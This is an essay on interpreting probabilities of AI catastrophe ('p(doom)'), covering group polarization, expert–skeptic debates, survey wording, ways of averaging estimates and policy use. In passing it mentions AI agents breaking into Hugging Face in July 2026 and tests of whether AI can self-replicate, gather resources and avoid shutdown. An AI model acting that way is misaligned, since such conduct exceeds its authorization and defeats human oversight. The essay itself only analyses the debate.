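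It is also hard to predict which way a group should move on p(doom) because, as Sunstein points out, polarization depends on how people frame the question. Suppose a group's members average 10%, so they think catastrophe is unlikely but are worried compared with most AI researchers. If they discuss whether AI will kill everyone, most start from "probably not" and could talk each other down. But most would start from "yes" in a discussion of whether governments are neglecting the danger, and they could talk each other up. Group polarization therefore doesn't imply that every worried group will drift towards 100%.

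### When a more extreme answer is the right one

A group can polarize without anyone making a mistake. Suppose three friends each put the probability of AI catastrophe at 5%, which is odds of 1 to 19. Working separately, each finds a different argument for worrying that is strong enough to double the odds. That makes them 2 to 19, so each friend now says 2/21, or 9.5%. In the evening they meet and explain their arguments. If the arguments are independent and everyone finds all of them equally strong, the odds double three times:

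1/19 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 8/19

This is a probability of 8/27, or about 30%. All three friends now have a much higher estimate than any of them had that afternoon, and it is correct given what they know.

But suppose they had all found the same argument in one popular essay, and each explained it in different words. They would still have only one argument, so the right answer would still be 9.5%. Anyone who went to 30% would have counted the same evidence three times. People can easily make this mistake about AI, because many of the arguments for worrying come from a small number of writers, and so do many of the replies.

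| What the friends have heard by the evening | Odds of catastrophe | Correct estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Three independent arguments for worrying | 8 to 19 | 30% |
| One argument for worrying, three times | 2 to 19 | 9.5% |
| Three independent arguments against worrying | 1 to 152 | 0.65% |
| All six independent arguments | 1 to 19 | 5% |

The third row describes a different group of friends, who also started at 5% but happened to find arguments that each halve the odds. They are now at 0.65% and the other group is at 30%, though nobody in either group reasoned badly about the arguments they heard. Sunstein similarly thinks that people in polarizing groups mostly behave rationally, but that doing so can still lead them into error. A sensible member of a one-sided group would allow for good arguments that nobody present is likely to think of.

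### Partisans who became more accurate

People who share a bias can also correct each other. In *The Wisdom of Partisan Crowds* (2019), Joshua Becker, Ethan Porter and Damon Centola asked Democrats and Republicans to estimate politically sensitive figures. Participants then saw estimates from members of their own party and could revise their answers. The estimates became more accurate, and the two parties' estimates moved closer together even though neither had seen the other's. Theories of polarization had implied that each party would become more extreme and less accurate.

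A likely reason is that people who know more about a subject are harder to sway. Suppose the true figure is 10, and four members of a party guess 12, 14, 20 and 34, for an average of 20. The two who are nearly right are confident and don't move. The one who guessed 34 knows little about the subject, so he moves halfway towards the average, to 27. The new average is 18.25, which is closer to the truth, even though all four started out too high.

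This may not work for p(doom). If the same four numbers were percentages and the person who said 34% were the confident one, the two lowest would move halfway towards the average of 20%, to 16% and 17%, and the new average would be 21.75%. Sunstein notes that people with extreme positions tend to hold them more confidently. On a question with a known answer, confidence often comes from knowledge. But no one has learned the right answer to a question about AI extinction, so it's much less clear that the most confident people are the best informed.

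The participants in Becker's experiment also wanted to be accurate. In George Washington University's *Echo Chambers May Not Be as Dangerous as You Think*, Becker cautions that a group that wants to stir up controversy might behave differently. In other experiments, seeing or discussing other people's answers sometimes improved estimates and sometimes led to herding, according to *Collective problem decomposition improves the wisdom of deliberative crowds* (2026). *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence* (2022) attributes part of the difference to how the first guesses are spread out. The safest conclusion is that a like-minded group won't necessarily become more extreme, especially if its members want to be accurate.

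### Eight weeks of argument between the concerned and the skeptics

When people start a discussion on opposite sides, persuasive arguments should bring them together, because each side hears reasons it had not considered. Social comparison should drive them apart, because each person wants to be a good member of their own side. Vinokur and Burnstein tested these predictions in *Depolarization of attitudes in groups* (1978), using 455 undergraduates in groups split about evenly between two views. The two sides moved much closer together, though a comparatively small amount of the usual polarization also appeared. According to Sunstein, the sides converged most on obscure facts, such as the US population in 1900, and least on familiar controversies, such as the death penalty.

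The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament left AI experts and superforecasters far apart on AI risk, and some readers suspected that the two groups had not spent enough time on each other's arguments. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes the institute's follow-up in April and May 2023 with 11 skeptics and 11 concerned participants. The skeptics were nine superforecasters and two experts who had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament. The concerned participants were mostly safety researchers, many of them recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the project.

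The project lasted eight weeks. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other group, in which the two had to summarise each other's views. Participants also argued on a private forum, where moderators stepped in when people became combative. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. Everyone estimated the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The organisers defined an existential catastrophe as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

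| Group | Median at the start | Median at the end | Mean at the start | Mean at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 28.4% | 23.8% |
| Skeptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.54% | 0.46% |

The gap between the two groups' medians narrowed from 24.9 to 19.9 percentage points, or from about 2.5 to 2.3 in log-odds. Almost all of the narrowing in percentage points came from the concerned, but about two fifths of the narrowing in log-odds came from the skeptics. Six of the concerned lowered their estimates and none raised them. Five skeptics raised their estimates, not counting one who only corrected a typing error, and four lowered theirs.

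The skeptics' arguments seem to have had little to do with why some concerned participants lowered their estimates. Three of the six who did so said governments and the public were taking the danger more seriously. One of these three went from 60% to 30%, partly because of "a public statement by most of the leading figures", presumably the extinction statement of 30 May. A fourth had learned more about how often other species died out after humans appeared. A fifth now thought AI was more likely to take over without causing extinction or collapse, and the sixth gave no reason.

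The public alarm made some worried people less worried. This makes sense, because a warning that people heed makes the disaster less likely. A concerned person can therefore lower their p(doom) without conceding anything to the skeptics. Conversely, someone who thinks the backlash has made regulation less likely has a good reason to raise theirs. An observer might mistake that increase for group polarization.

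After eight weeks, the two groups could summarise each other's arguments well but remained far apart. If they had disagreed only because they had heard different arguments, like the two groups of friends, they should have moved much closer. The result also counts against Field's suggestion that skeptics may simply not know the safety literature, at least for skeptics who spent 80 hours on it. But 22 people is a small sample, and the organisers chose them because they disagreed strongly. People with less settled opinions might have moved more.

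Small changes are also common in adversarial collaborations, in which opponents work together on a disputed question. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* (2025), about 34% of the scholars who had taken part in one said that someone had changed their beliefs, 24% said no one had, and 41% said it was complicated. Rosenberg and colleagues published their results in a journal as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (2025), with a subtitle about the limits of the method.

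#### What they disagreed about

Both groups expected very capable AI. The median skeptic gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. They differed much more about when AI would replace humans as the main force deciding what happens in the world. The concerned group's median date was 2045, and the skeptics' was 2450.

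The gap nearly closed when the two groups forecast the next thousand years. The concerned gave a median probability of 40%, and the skeptics 30%, to a set of bad outcomes from AI that included extinction, the loss of half the population, and very low well-being. Several skeptics objected to being placed on the unworried side. One wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk". If asked for their p(doom) without a date, these skeptics might have given answers similar to those of the concerned group.

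Rosenberg and colleagues trace much of the remaining disagreement to general views about the world. The skeptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned started from the extinction of many large mammals on most continents after humans arrived. The concerned also put more trust in theoretical arguments with many steps, while the skeptics wanted to see AI do something dangerous. The Hugging Face attack of July 2026 is at least the kind of evidence the skeptics were asking for.

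Participants also looked for "cruxes", questions whose answers would change their minds. For example, a concerned person who puts the risk of catastrophe at 25% might see a 20% chance that a reassuring event happens by 2030. She would go down to 6.2% if it happened and up to 29.7% if it didn't. The weighted average is still 25%, since she can't expect in advance to move in a particular direction. One of the best cruxes for the two groups together was whether METR or a similar organisation would find by 2030 that AI can copy itself, gather resources and avoid shutdown. But even learning the answer would, on average, narrow the gap between a typical pair by only about 5%, from 22.7 to 21.5 percentage points.

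For each group, another highly informative crux was whether their own peers would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is more likely because participants would take a change of mind among people they trust as a sign of important new evidence than because they would want to stay in good standing. That is reasonable for any one person, but if a whole camp does it, everyone may wait for everyone else while the evidence builds up. If a few respected members then change their minds, the others may follow in a cascade.

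### Audiences in Toronto and at Harvard

On 22 June 2023, Bengio and Tegmark debated LeCun and Mitchell in Toronto on whether AI research and development "poses an existential threat". Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023) reports a three-point swing in the audience vote and a win for LeCun and Mitchell. A commenter on von Wendt's *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk* (2023) quotes the organisers' totals as 67% in favour before the debate and 64% after it.

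The audience vote moved a net 3 percentage points toward LeCun and Mitchell's side. Munk Debates (2023) described this as only 3% of the audience changing their opinions, but the vote would have moved just as much if 20% had switched to that side and 17% had switched away from it. Although 92% had said before the debate that they were willing to change their minds, the totals don't show how many did.

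Even the three-point swing may not be real. Von Wendt reports that the voting system failed in the hall, so the organisers collected the second vote by email. If 500 people replied, the margin of error on that vote alone would be about four points. People who cared enough to reply may also have differed from the rest. And the vote was yes or no, so someone whose estimate rose from 5% to 15% might have voted the same way twice.

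Von Wendt, who is firmly on the concerned side, thought that Bengio and Tegmark had much stronger arguments than LeCun and Mitchell. One commenter preferred LeCun and Mitchell's points but moved towards Bengio, mostly because LeCun and Mitchell had said only things the commenter already knew and agreed with. Persuasive-arguments theory predicts this, though it is only one person. Bengio also wrote in to correct von Wendt, who had listed him as giving existential risk a probability of 10–50%. Bengio had meant the probability of superhuman AI, and the figure came from a show of hands at a workshop.

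The Harvard event of March 2026 was closer to a case of a like-minded audience hearing its own view. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and coauthor of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke for about 13 minutes. The physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him for 35 minutes, raising common counterarguments, before the audience asked questions. Kestin and Soares also wrote the paper, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, so Soares helped assess the effect of his own talk.

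About 180 people attended, and the before and after answers of 89 could be matched. The median rose from 50% to 70%, but this exaggerates the change, because people chose from seven ranges and the median moved from the 40–60% range to the next, 60–80%. The mean, calculated from the midpoints of the ranges, rose by about six points, from 50.5% to 56.9%. Twenty-nine people went up, six went down and 54 stayed in the same range.

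| How much they knew about the subject | People | Went up | Went down | Average change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

The two groups started with similar estimates, so a lower starting point does not explain why the newcomers moved more. The pattern fits the persuasive-arguments explanation well, since a 13-minute summary of the case for worrying contains many new arguments for a newcomer but few for someone who has already read that case. The experts may have found the counterarguments more interesting, such as Kestin's suggestion that language models might understand human values better because they learn from human writing. But only two of the ten experts moved, which could easily be chance.

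Newcomers may also have been more eager to agree with a speaker they had just heard, although the survey was anonymous. Both surveys told people to assume that AI companies would proceed "largely unimpeded", which probably raised the answers but doesn't explain the increase, since the wording was the same each time. A more serious problem is that another 40 people answered only the first survey. If some of them left because the talk had not convinced them, the matched answers overstate its effect.

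The newcomers also became more confident, by an average of 0.8 points on a five-point scale, after about an hour of hearing mostly one side. A talk by LeCun might have moved a similar audience just as far in the other direction. Nobody arranged one for comparison, so it is impossible to separate the strength of Soares's arguments from the effect of hearing only one speaker.

### Do the camps disagree about AI or about loyalty?

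If people in the two camps were mainly showing loyalty, their reasons might have little substance, or might have more to do with values and enemies than with AI. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) studied the reasons guests gave on Lex Fridman's podcast between April 2018 and March 2026. They used several language models to break each guest's argument into premises, including unstated ones, and to sort the premises by type. Two people checked 200 of the arguments, and both accepted 196 without reservation.

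On existential risk, the researchers compared 87 optimistic conclusions with 106 pessimistic ones, pair by pair. When two conclusions contradicted each other, the researchers used the models to look for the "root" disagreements, the ones that would remain even if the speakers settled all the others.

| Type of premise | Average share of root disagreements | Expected share, from how often speakers used it |
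|---|---|---|
| Causes: what leads to what | 40.1% | 28.6% |
| Forecasts: what will happen | 25.7% | 10.7% |
| Facts: what is true now | 19.0% | 38.6% |
| Values: what is good or bad | 11.1% | 16.6% |

The few remaining disagreements are about definitions. Speakers often talked about present facts but seldom disagreed about them. LeCun and Yampolskiy, for example, both regard human extinction as unacceptable and agree about what AI can do today. They disagree about whether AI will become more capable slowly enough for safety measures to keep up, and whether people could recover from a failure. Rosenberg and colleagues found much the same kinds of disagreement in their video calls and forum discussions, so the pattern doesn't seem to come from what guests on one technical podcast like to discuss.

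This is good evidence that the dispute has real content, but it doesn't rule out loyalty as a cause of people's estimates. Koçak and colleagues studied only the reasoning people expressed, which may differ from what led them to their views. An accelerationist who had adopted a low p(doom) to please his friends would instead say that AI will improve gradually and that engineers will fix problems as they appear, and the models would classify this as a forecast and a causal belief. He might even believe it, as the numerate participants in Kahan's experiment believed their mistaken arithmetic.

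Koçak and colleagues warn that disagreements about forecasts and causes could harden into conflicts of identity and value. This would matter because evidence can settle a forecast but has much less effect on people's sense of who they are. Neither their study nor the others can show whether such hardening began in 2023. The adversarial collaboration ended on 31 May 2023, a week before Andreessen's first essay, and the Toronto vote came before most people had heard of e/acc. The Harvard audience gathered almost three years later. None of these studies followed people as they joined a camp, or compared them with similar people who joined neither.

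The podcast archive begins well before the autumn of 2023 and continues well after it, but Koçak and colleagues pooled all the years when they compared the two sides. Someone could divide the interviews by date and look at guests who appeared both before and after the camps formed. If their conclusions had become more extreme while their reasons stayed the same, that would be a sign of group loyalty. If they had also given new reasons, it would be much harder to tell whether the arguments or their friends had changed their minds.

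## How should a stated probability be read?

On a New York Times podcast, Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, said she had to be an optimist about whether AI would cause human extinction, then put the chance at about 15%. The economist Ezra Karger recounts this in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). Khan apparently meant the number to be reassuring, but the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2024) wrote in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that it was about a thousand times higher than anything they would call techno-optimist.

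A published p(doom) depends partly on what the person believes and partly on things that have nothing to do with AI:

| What else affects the number | Example |
|---|---|
| Definition | The same beliefs give 3% for extinction within ten years and 20% for losing control if someone builds the AI |
| Rounding | A person who thinks "very unlikely" says 1%, and one who has no idea says 50% |
| Format of the question | The same people answer 2% or 1 in 30 million |
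| Audience | A person who believes 10% says 30% to safety researchers, or zero to accelerationists |

For low estimates, the format of the question can matter far more than expressive reporting (the last row), which gets most of the attention when people accuse each other of bad faith.

Rounding is hard to detect in one answer but shows up in surveys. Rethink Priorities (2024), a research organisation, describes an earlier survey in which it asked Americans to estimate the chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100. The median was around 15%, but the most common answer was about 1%. Probably few of the people who gave that answer had compared it with 0.1% or 2%. Because 1 is the smallest whole number above zero, 1% is a natural way to say that something is possible but not worth worrying about.

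### From 2% to 1 in 30 million

Karger and his colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 912 college graduates for comparison with the experts and superforecasters in their 2022 tournament. They first asked for the probability of extinction by 2100 as a percentage. Later they asked the same group to fill in the X in "a 1-in-X chance" and gave them ten examples of known probabilities, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), a person dying from lightning (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million).

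| Wording | Median for extinction from any cause | Median for extinction caused by AI |
|---|---|---|
| A percentage, without examples | 5% | 2% |
| "1-in-X", with examples | 1 in 15 million | 1 in 30 million |

Since 2% is 1 in 50, the second answer about AI is 600,000 times lower than the first, although nobody had given these people any new information about AI.

The examples may have anchored participants, since people who have just read a lot of tiny numbers may write down a tiny number themselves. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that when his team tried removing the least likely examples, several participants chose the lowest number still on the list. They may have meant "as unlikely as anything you can name". Percentages anchor people too, towards the range from 1 to 99. Because the experiment changed both the examples and the format, from percentages to odds, it can't show how much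 each contributed.

Older surveys had found something similar. *Public Opinion about Existential Risk* describes two samples of more than 200 people who answered an identically worded question. The median was 1% in one and 0.00001% in the other. Respondents chose from eighteen options, six of them below 1%. The researchers in a separate 2015 study labelled their lowest option, 1 in 100, "No chance, almost no chance", so respondents could not give an estimate as low as one in a million.

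Experts are probably less easily swayed, because many had settled on a number before anyone asked. Karger's team had not yet tried the second wording on experts or superforecasters when he gave the interview. But the format of a question does affect AI researchers' answers. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers, some respondents estimated how many years it would be until there was a 50% chance of machines outperforming people at every task, and their combined answer was 17 years. Others estimated the probability for fixed dates, and their answers implied 34 years.

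Researchers can find out which question formats work better by asking about a rare event in several ways and seeing which way produces answers closest to its recorded frequency. Karger's example is the number of Americans who die from bee and wasp stings. Until researchers have a good answer, a reader should be wary of comparing a 1% from one survey with a 0.001% from another, because the respondents may have had much the same level of risk in mind.

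### One number for two camps

People often want a single estimate for the whole field. In the 2023 project that had skeptics and concerned participants argue for eight weeks, the medians at the end were 0.12% and 20%. Their ordinary average is

(0.12% + 20%) ÷ 2 ≈ 10%

The other common method is to average the log-odds, which is the same as multiplying the two odds and taking the square root. The odds are about 0.0012 and 0.25, so the result is

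√(0.0012 × 0.25) ≈ 0.0173, a probability of about 1.7%

The ordinary average suits someone who thinks that one camp has the right number and considers the two camps equally likely to have it. Her overall estimate is half of 20% plus half of 0.12%, or about 10%. The skeptics' exact number hardly affects this result, which would be 10% even if they had said zero.

Averaging log-odds suits someone who thinks both camps are estimating the same thing and that each is as likely to be too high as too low by any given factor. It also gives the same result whether new evidence is applied before or after averaging. If an event should double everyone's odds of catastrophe, the log-odds method gives about 3.4% either way. The ordinary average gives 16.8% if each camp updates first and 18.3% if the average is updated afterwards.

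The weakness of the log-odds method is that very small numbers dominate it, and people seem to be worst at choosing those numbers. If the skeptics had said 0.0012%, the result would have dropped from 1.7% to 0.17%. Some superforecasters in the 2022 tournament answered zero, which would make the average zero. The highest superforecaster estimate for extinction by AI was about 100 billion times the lowest nonzero estimate.

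In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, an essay for a prize competition, Bates put the risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AI at about 1.6%. He argued that "means are misleading" when the uncertainty covers several orders of magnitude, because we more likely than not live in a world where the risk is below 3%. In the essay's forum discussion, he accepted that there was also a reasonable argument for using simple means.

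Suppose there is a 90% chance that AI is easy to control, with a 0.1% risk of catastrophe, and a 10% chance that it is hard to control, with a 50% risk. AI is then probably easy to control, but the overall chance of catastrophe is 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 50%, or about 5%, and that is the number to use when deciding how much to spend on prevention. Bates's approach is more useful for deciding what to research, since it would be very valuable to learn whether AI is easy or hard to control.

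A third option is to take the median. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that, on questions whose answers are now known, the median of participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than individual forecasts. The median works less well when forecasters split into two camps with nobody in between. In a group of 11 skeptics and 10 concerned people, the median is a skeptic's forecast, but replacing one skeptic with a concerned person would move it to the other camp, so the result depends on who was invited.

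#### Why a thousand supporters may count as two

All these methods give too much weight to large groups if their members got their opinions from the same place. Karger remembers an expert in the tournament basing a forecast on a book by the philosopher Toby Ord, and a superforecaster replying that this was one philosopher's opinion and not evidence.Statisticians have a formula for how much shared sources matter. If n people's errors have a correlation of ρ with each other, their average is only as accurate as that of this many independent people:

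n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

If the errors in people's estimates have a correlation of 0.5, 11 people count as 1.8 independent people and 1,000 count as 2.0. At that correlation, no crowd can count as more than two, because the shared part of the error doesn't shrink as more people join. Nobody has measured the correlation within either camp, and 0.5 is only an example. But if the correlation is anywhere near that high, it makes almost no difference which camp has more members.

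When two camps disagree this much, it is usually best to report both numbers. Someone who needs a single number for a budget can take the ordinary average, provided she gives each camp an even chance of being right.

### What 241 language models agreed on

For *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (November 2026), Kauk asked 241 language models from 33 developers the extinction question from the 2023 survey of AI researchers, word for word. Each model answered five times, with no web access.

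| | Language models | AI researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 10.0% | 5% |
| Mean | 10.2% | 16.2% |
| Middle 90% of answers | 3.5% to 15.8% | 0% to 70% |

The close agreement among the 241 models doesn't show that the matter is nearly settled, because they learned from much the same text, including the published estimates. In 18% of their explanations they mentioned surveys, forecasters, experts or other researchers. Kauk doesn't regard the answers as independent judgments, and thinks they plausibly reflect an average of what people have written, shaped by the companies' later training. He warns that AI may convey a consensus that doesn't exist among humans. The answers also vary less among newer models, with a standard deviation of 5.5 points for models released before March 5, 2026, and 3.4 points for those released from then on.

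Estimates rose from about 7% for the cheapest models to about 13% for the most expensive, which tend to be more capable. Simple echoing doesn't explain this so well. The more capable models may have more accurate information about what AI can do, or they may just have memorized more of what worried people have written. Letting a model reason for longer barely changed its estimate. Kauk suggests testing whether models trained without the published estimates give similar answers.

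Until someone does that, the 10% shouldn't count as a new opinion. It may soon look like one, because people will quote it, later models will be trained on the quotations, and each repetition will seem to confirm the one before.

### Reading one number

Taking a person's stated probability at face value is usually not the best way to learn what they believe. Yann LeCun is a good test case because his estimate is extreme and he has discussed the subject for a decade.

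1. Find the exact question. A 2025 list has LeCun at below 0.01%. The figure probably comes from his remark that AI is less likely to wipe us out than an asteroid. Taken literally, that would mean less than about one in a million this century, a hundred times lower than the list. It also covers only extinction, and not a permanent loss of control.

2. Look for earlier statements. LeCun's main argument dates from 2019, so the camps of 2023 can't have produced his view. His job at Meta gave him a commercial reason to play down the danger, but his opinion stayed the same after he left, though he now has an AI company of his own.

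3. Compare public answers with anonymous ones. If LeCun has ever answered an anonymous survey, nobody can tell which answer was his. The next best thing is to see what people say when they have no audience to please. At least a tenth of the superforecasters in the 2022 tournament put extinction by AI before 2100 below 0.00002%, or one in five million. An estimate like LeCun's therefore doesn't need loyalty to explain it.

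4. Ask what evidence would change the number. The skeptics in the 2023 project gave a good answer. They saw only about a 1% chance that testers would find by 2030 that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being switched off, but said that such a finding would raise their estimate from 0.1% to 1%. LeCun said he had "zero concerns" after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which could mean that nothing would move him. But if the incident had made him think catastrophe five times as likely, he would have gone from one in a million to five in a million, and could still have truthfully said the same thing. An interviewer would learn more by asking which event would take him to 1%.

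5. Check whether the person's actions fit. LeCun is building AI that plans towards explicit objectives within limits, as one would expect from someone who thinks safety is an engineering problem. This would be odd behaviour for a person who secretly believed 50%. It would not be odd for one who believed 1%, so his actions rule out less than his admirers might like.

LeCun has very probably believed for years that extinction by AI is unlikely. But readers can learn almost nothing about him from the difference between 0.01% and one in a million, because the figure may depend on who converted his asteroid comparison into a percentage.

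### Extreme numbers can be right

Readers can't get a reliable estimate just by throwing out LeCun's at one end and Eliezer Yudkowsky's 95% at the other, because there is no particular reason to expect the true probability to be in the middle. If the chance of a giant asteroid killing everyone this century is about one in a million, a person who discarded every answer below 1% would overestimate it by a factor of at least 10,000.

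Being in a camp is also a weak reason to doubt someone's extreme view, because people with extreme views have the most reason to join a camp. Yudkowsky and LeCun both held their views long before the camps existed.

When a reader has evidence that loyalty affected a stated probability, she should give it less weight rather than adjust it toward the middle. Suppose everything else she knows leaves her at 2%, and a man at an e/acc party tells her "zero". If he would have said zero whatever he believed, she has learned nothing from his answer. She should stay at 2%, without compromising at 1% or going up because she dislikes accelerationists. The same applies if someone at a safety conference would say 90% whatever they believed.

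The recent record of AI forecasting is another reason not to trust only moderate opinion. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers 38 questions from 2022 that had resolved by mid-2025. Experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate overall, and both groups underestimated how fast AI would improve. Someone who had discarded the most extreme forecasts of AI progress would have discarded some of the more accurate ones. This doesn't show that anyone's p(doom) is right, because p(doom) also depends on whether people keep control of AI.

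### Are the numbers any use to governments?

Narayanan and Kapoor think governments should ignore these probabilities. They do not object to forecasting as research, or to companies using it. But they argue that a democratic government has to justify restrictions to the people it restricts, and that a hunch is not a good enough reason to restrict a company that wants to release an open model.

A forecaster could base a probability of AI catastrophe on past cases, a theory or personal judgment. There are no past cases to count. Forecasters have tried comparisons with the extinction of other animals and the industrial revolution, but these reveal little about whether people could lose control of a superintelligence. A good theory can make up for missing cases. Nobody has recorded a giant asteroid strike, but scientists can work out how often to expect one from thousands of small impacts, and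 estimate the damage from physics. AI has no equivalent theory. That leaves the forecaster's own judgment, which varies widely. In the 2022 tournament, a high estimate from the AI experts was at least a hundred times a low one from the superforecasters.

They also argue that a track record can't show whom to trust. They imagine one forecaster who always knows the true probability and another who is just as good but never gives a probability below 1%. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100%, it would take around a hundred million forecasts to tell which forecaster was better under one standard scoring rule, and around a trillion under another. A person who greatly exaggerates rare dangers could therefore have an excellent track record.

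The thought experiment proves less than they say. The numbers are so large because only one question in a hundred is about an event rare enough to matter. Someone testing the second forecaster would ask only about rare events. If he gave 1% to events that actually happen one time in a million, about 300 questions would be enough to expose him, because if he were right there would be only a 5% chance that none of the events happened. Their point about similarity still holds. A forecaster who is excellent on bee stings may be hopeless on superintelligence. In the tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found no correlation between people's accuracy on short-run questions and their beliefs about existential risk, so even identifying the best forecasters wouldn't settle the argument. Before the tournament began, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) had themselves called such contests "misaligned"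 with the goal of useful forecasts on this subject, because feedback comes so slowly (*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*).

Narayanan and Kapoor also give reasons why estimates may be too high. People who expect AI to change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and a high p(doom) can signal commitment to the cause. They leave the reasons estimates may be too low to a footnote, where they say the burden of proof is on those who want restrictions. That is a defensible political view, but it can't show whether the estimates are too high or too low.

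The Doom Debates podcast episode *P(Doom) Estimates Shouldn't Inform Policy??* (2024) accused them of misunderstanding the basics of Bayesian reasoning. This is unfair, since they say explicitly that they don't object in principle to giving probabilities for unique events.

A reader commenting on their essay made a better objection. In the essay, they write that restricting AI development is unnecessary and would probably increase the risk, but how do they know that if nobody can estimate the risk? Advising governments not to restrict AI depends on a judgment about the probability of disaster as much as advising them to restrict it does.

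In *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (2024), Hickman, who worked for the forecasting platform Metaculus, notes that "negligible" is also an estimate, only a vaguer one, and that numbers let people see where they disagree. In her example, you put the risk from AI at one in a million and she puts it at 10%. You also give a 1% chance to an AI-assisted cyberattack shutting down the US power grid for a day, and she gives it 80%. When the attack happens, you raise your estimate of the risk from AI to one in a thousand, while she raises hers only to 10.2%.

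Her example shows the value of numbers in a way she may not have intended, because the probabilities it gives you are inconsistent. A 1% chance of the attack, times a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe after it, is ten in a million, so you can't also believe that the total risk is one in a million. If you had said "very unlikely" before the attack and "a bit worrying" afterwards, nobody could have caught the mistake.

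Hickman also describes how Metaculus users put the chance of Russia invading Ukraine at 34% in mid-December 2021, 45% in late January and 70% on 11 February, while respected publications were still printing articles saying it wouldn't happen. This is good evidence that forecasts can help without a clear set of past cases. But the outcome was known within weeks, and Russia had invaded Ukraine before.

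Some people think governments don't need a precise number. According to *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research*, even a 1% chance of developing, within a decade, a technology that humanity might not survive justifies urgent research and precautions. Growiec and Prettner reach a similar conclusion about spending on safety, which holds under a wide variety of assumptions in their model. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this sort of reasoning to Pascal's wager, in which an infinite reward makes any chance of God's existence, however small, a reason to believe. That is a sound objection to multiplying a one-in-a-trillion chance by all the people who might ever live, but not to acting on a 1% chance, a level of risk that people routinely pay to avoid.

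In practice the two sides may want similar things. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) advise officials to use forecasts to choose scenarios to prepare for, as defence planners do with a war over Taiwan, and not to argue about the exact probability. They also want forecasters to say how the probability would change under different policies, because an official can't tell from a bare 20% whether anything she does would lower it. Narayanan and Kapoor likewise favour policies that make sense across a range of estimates and are useful even if the risk is negligible. The reader who objected to their essay would add that the policies should also be useful if the risk is high.

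Measures with small downsides can be judged without a precise probability. If a safety test delays a new model by a week, it is probably worth doing whether the risk of catastrophe is 0.12% or 20%. A ten-year ban on the most advanced AI might be well worth it at 20% but not at 0.12%, because the ban could lead to a great many deaths if AI is as good for medicine as its supporters expect. A government considering such a ban has to ask how likely catastrophe is, even if nobody can give it a good answer.
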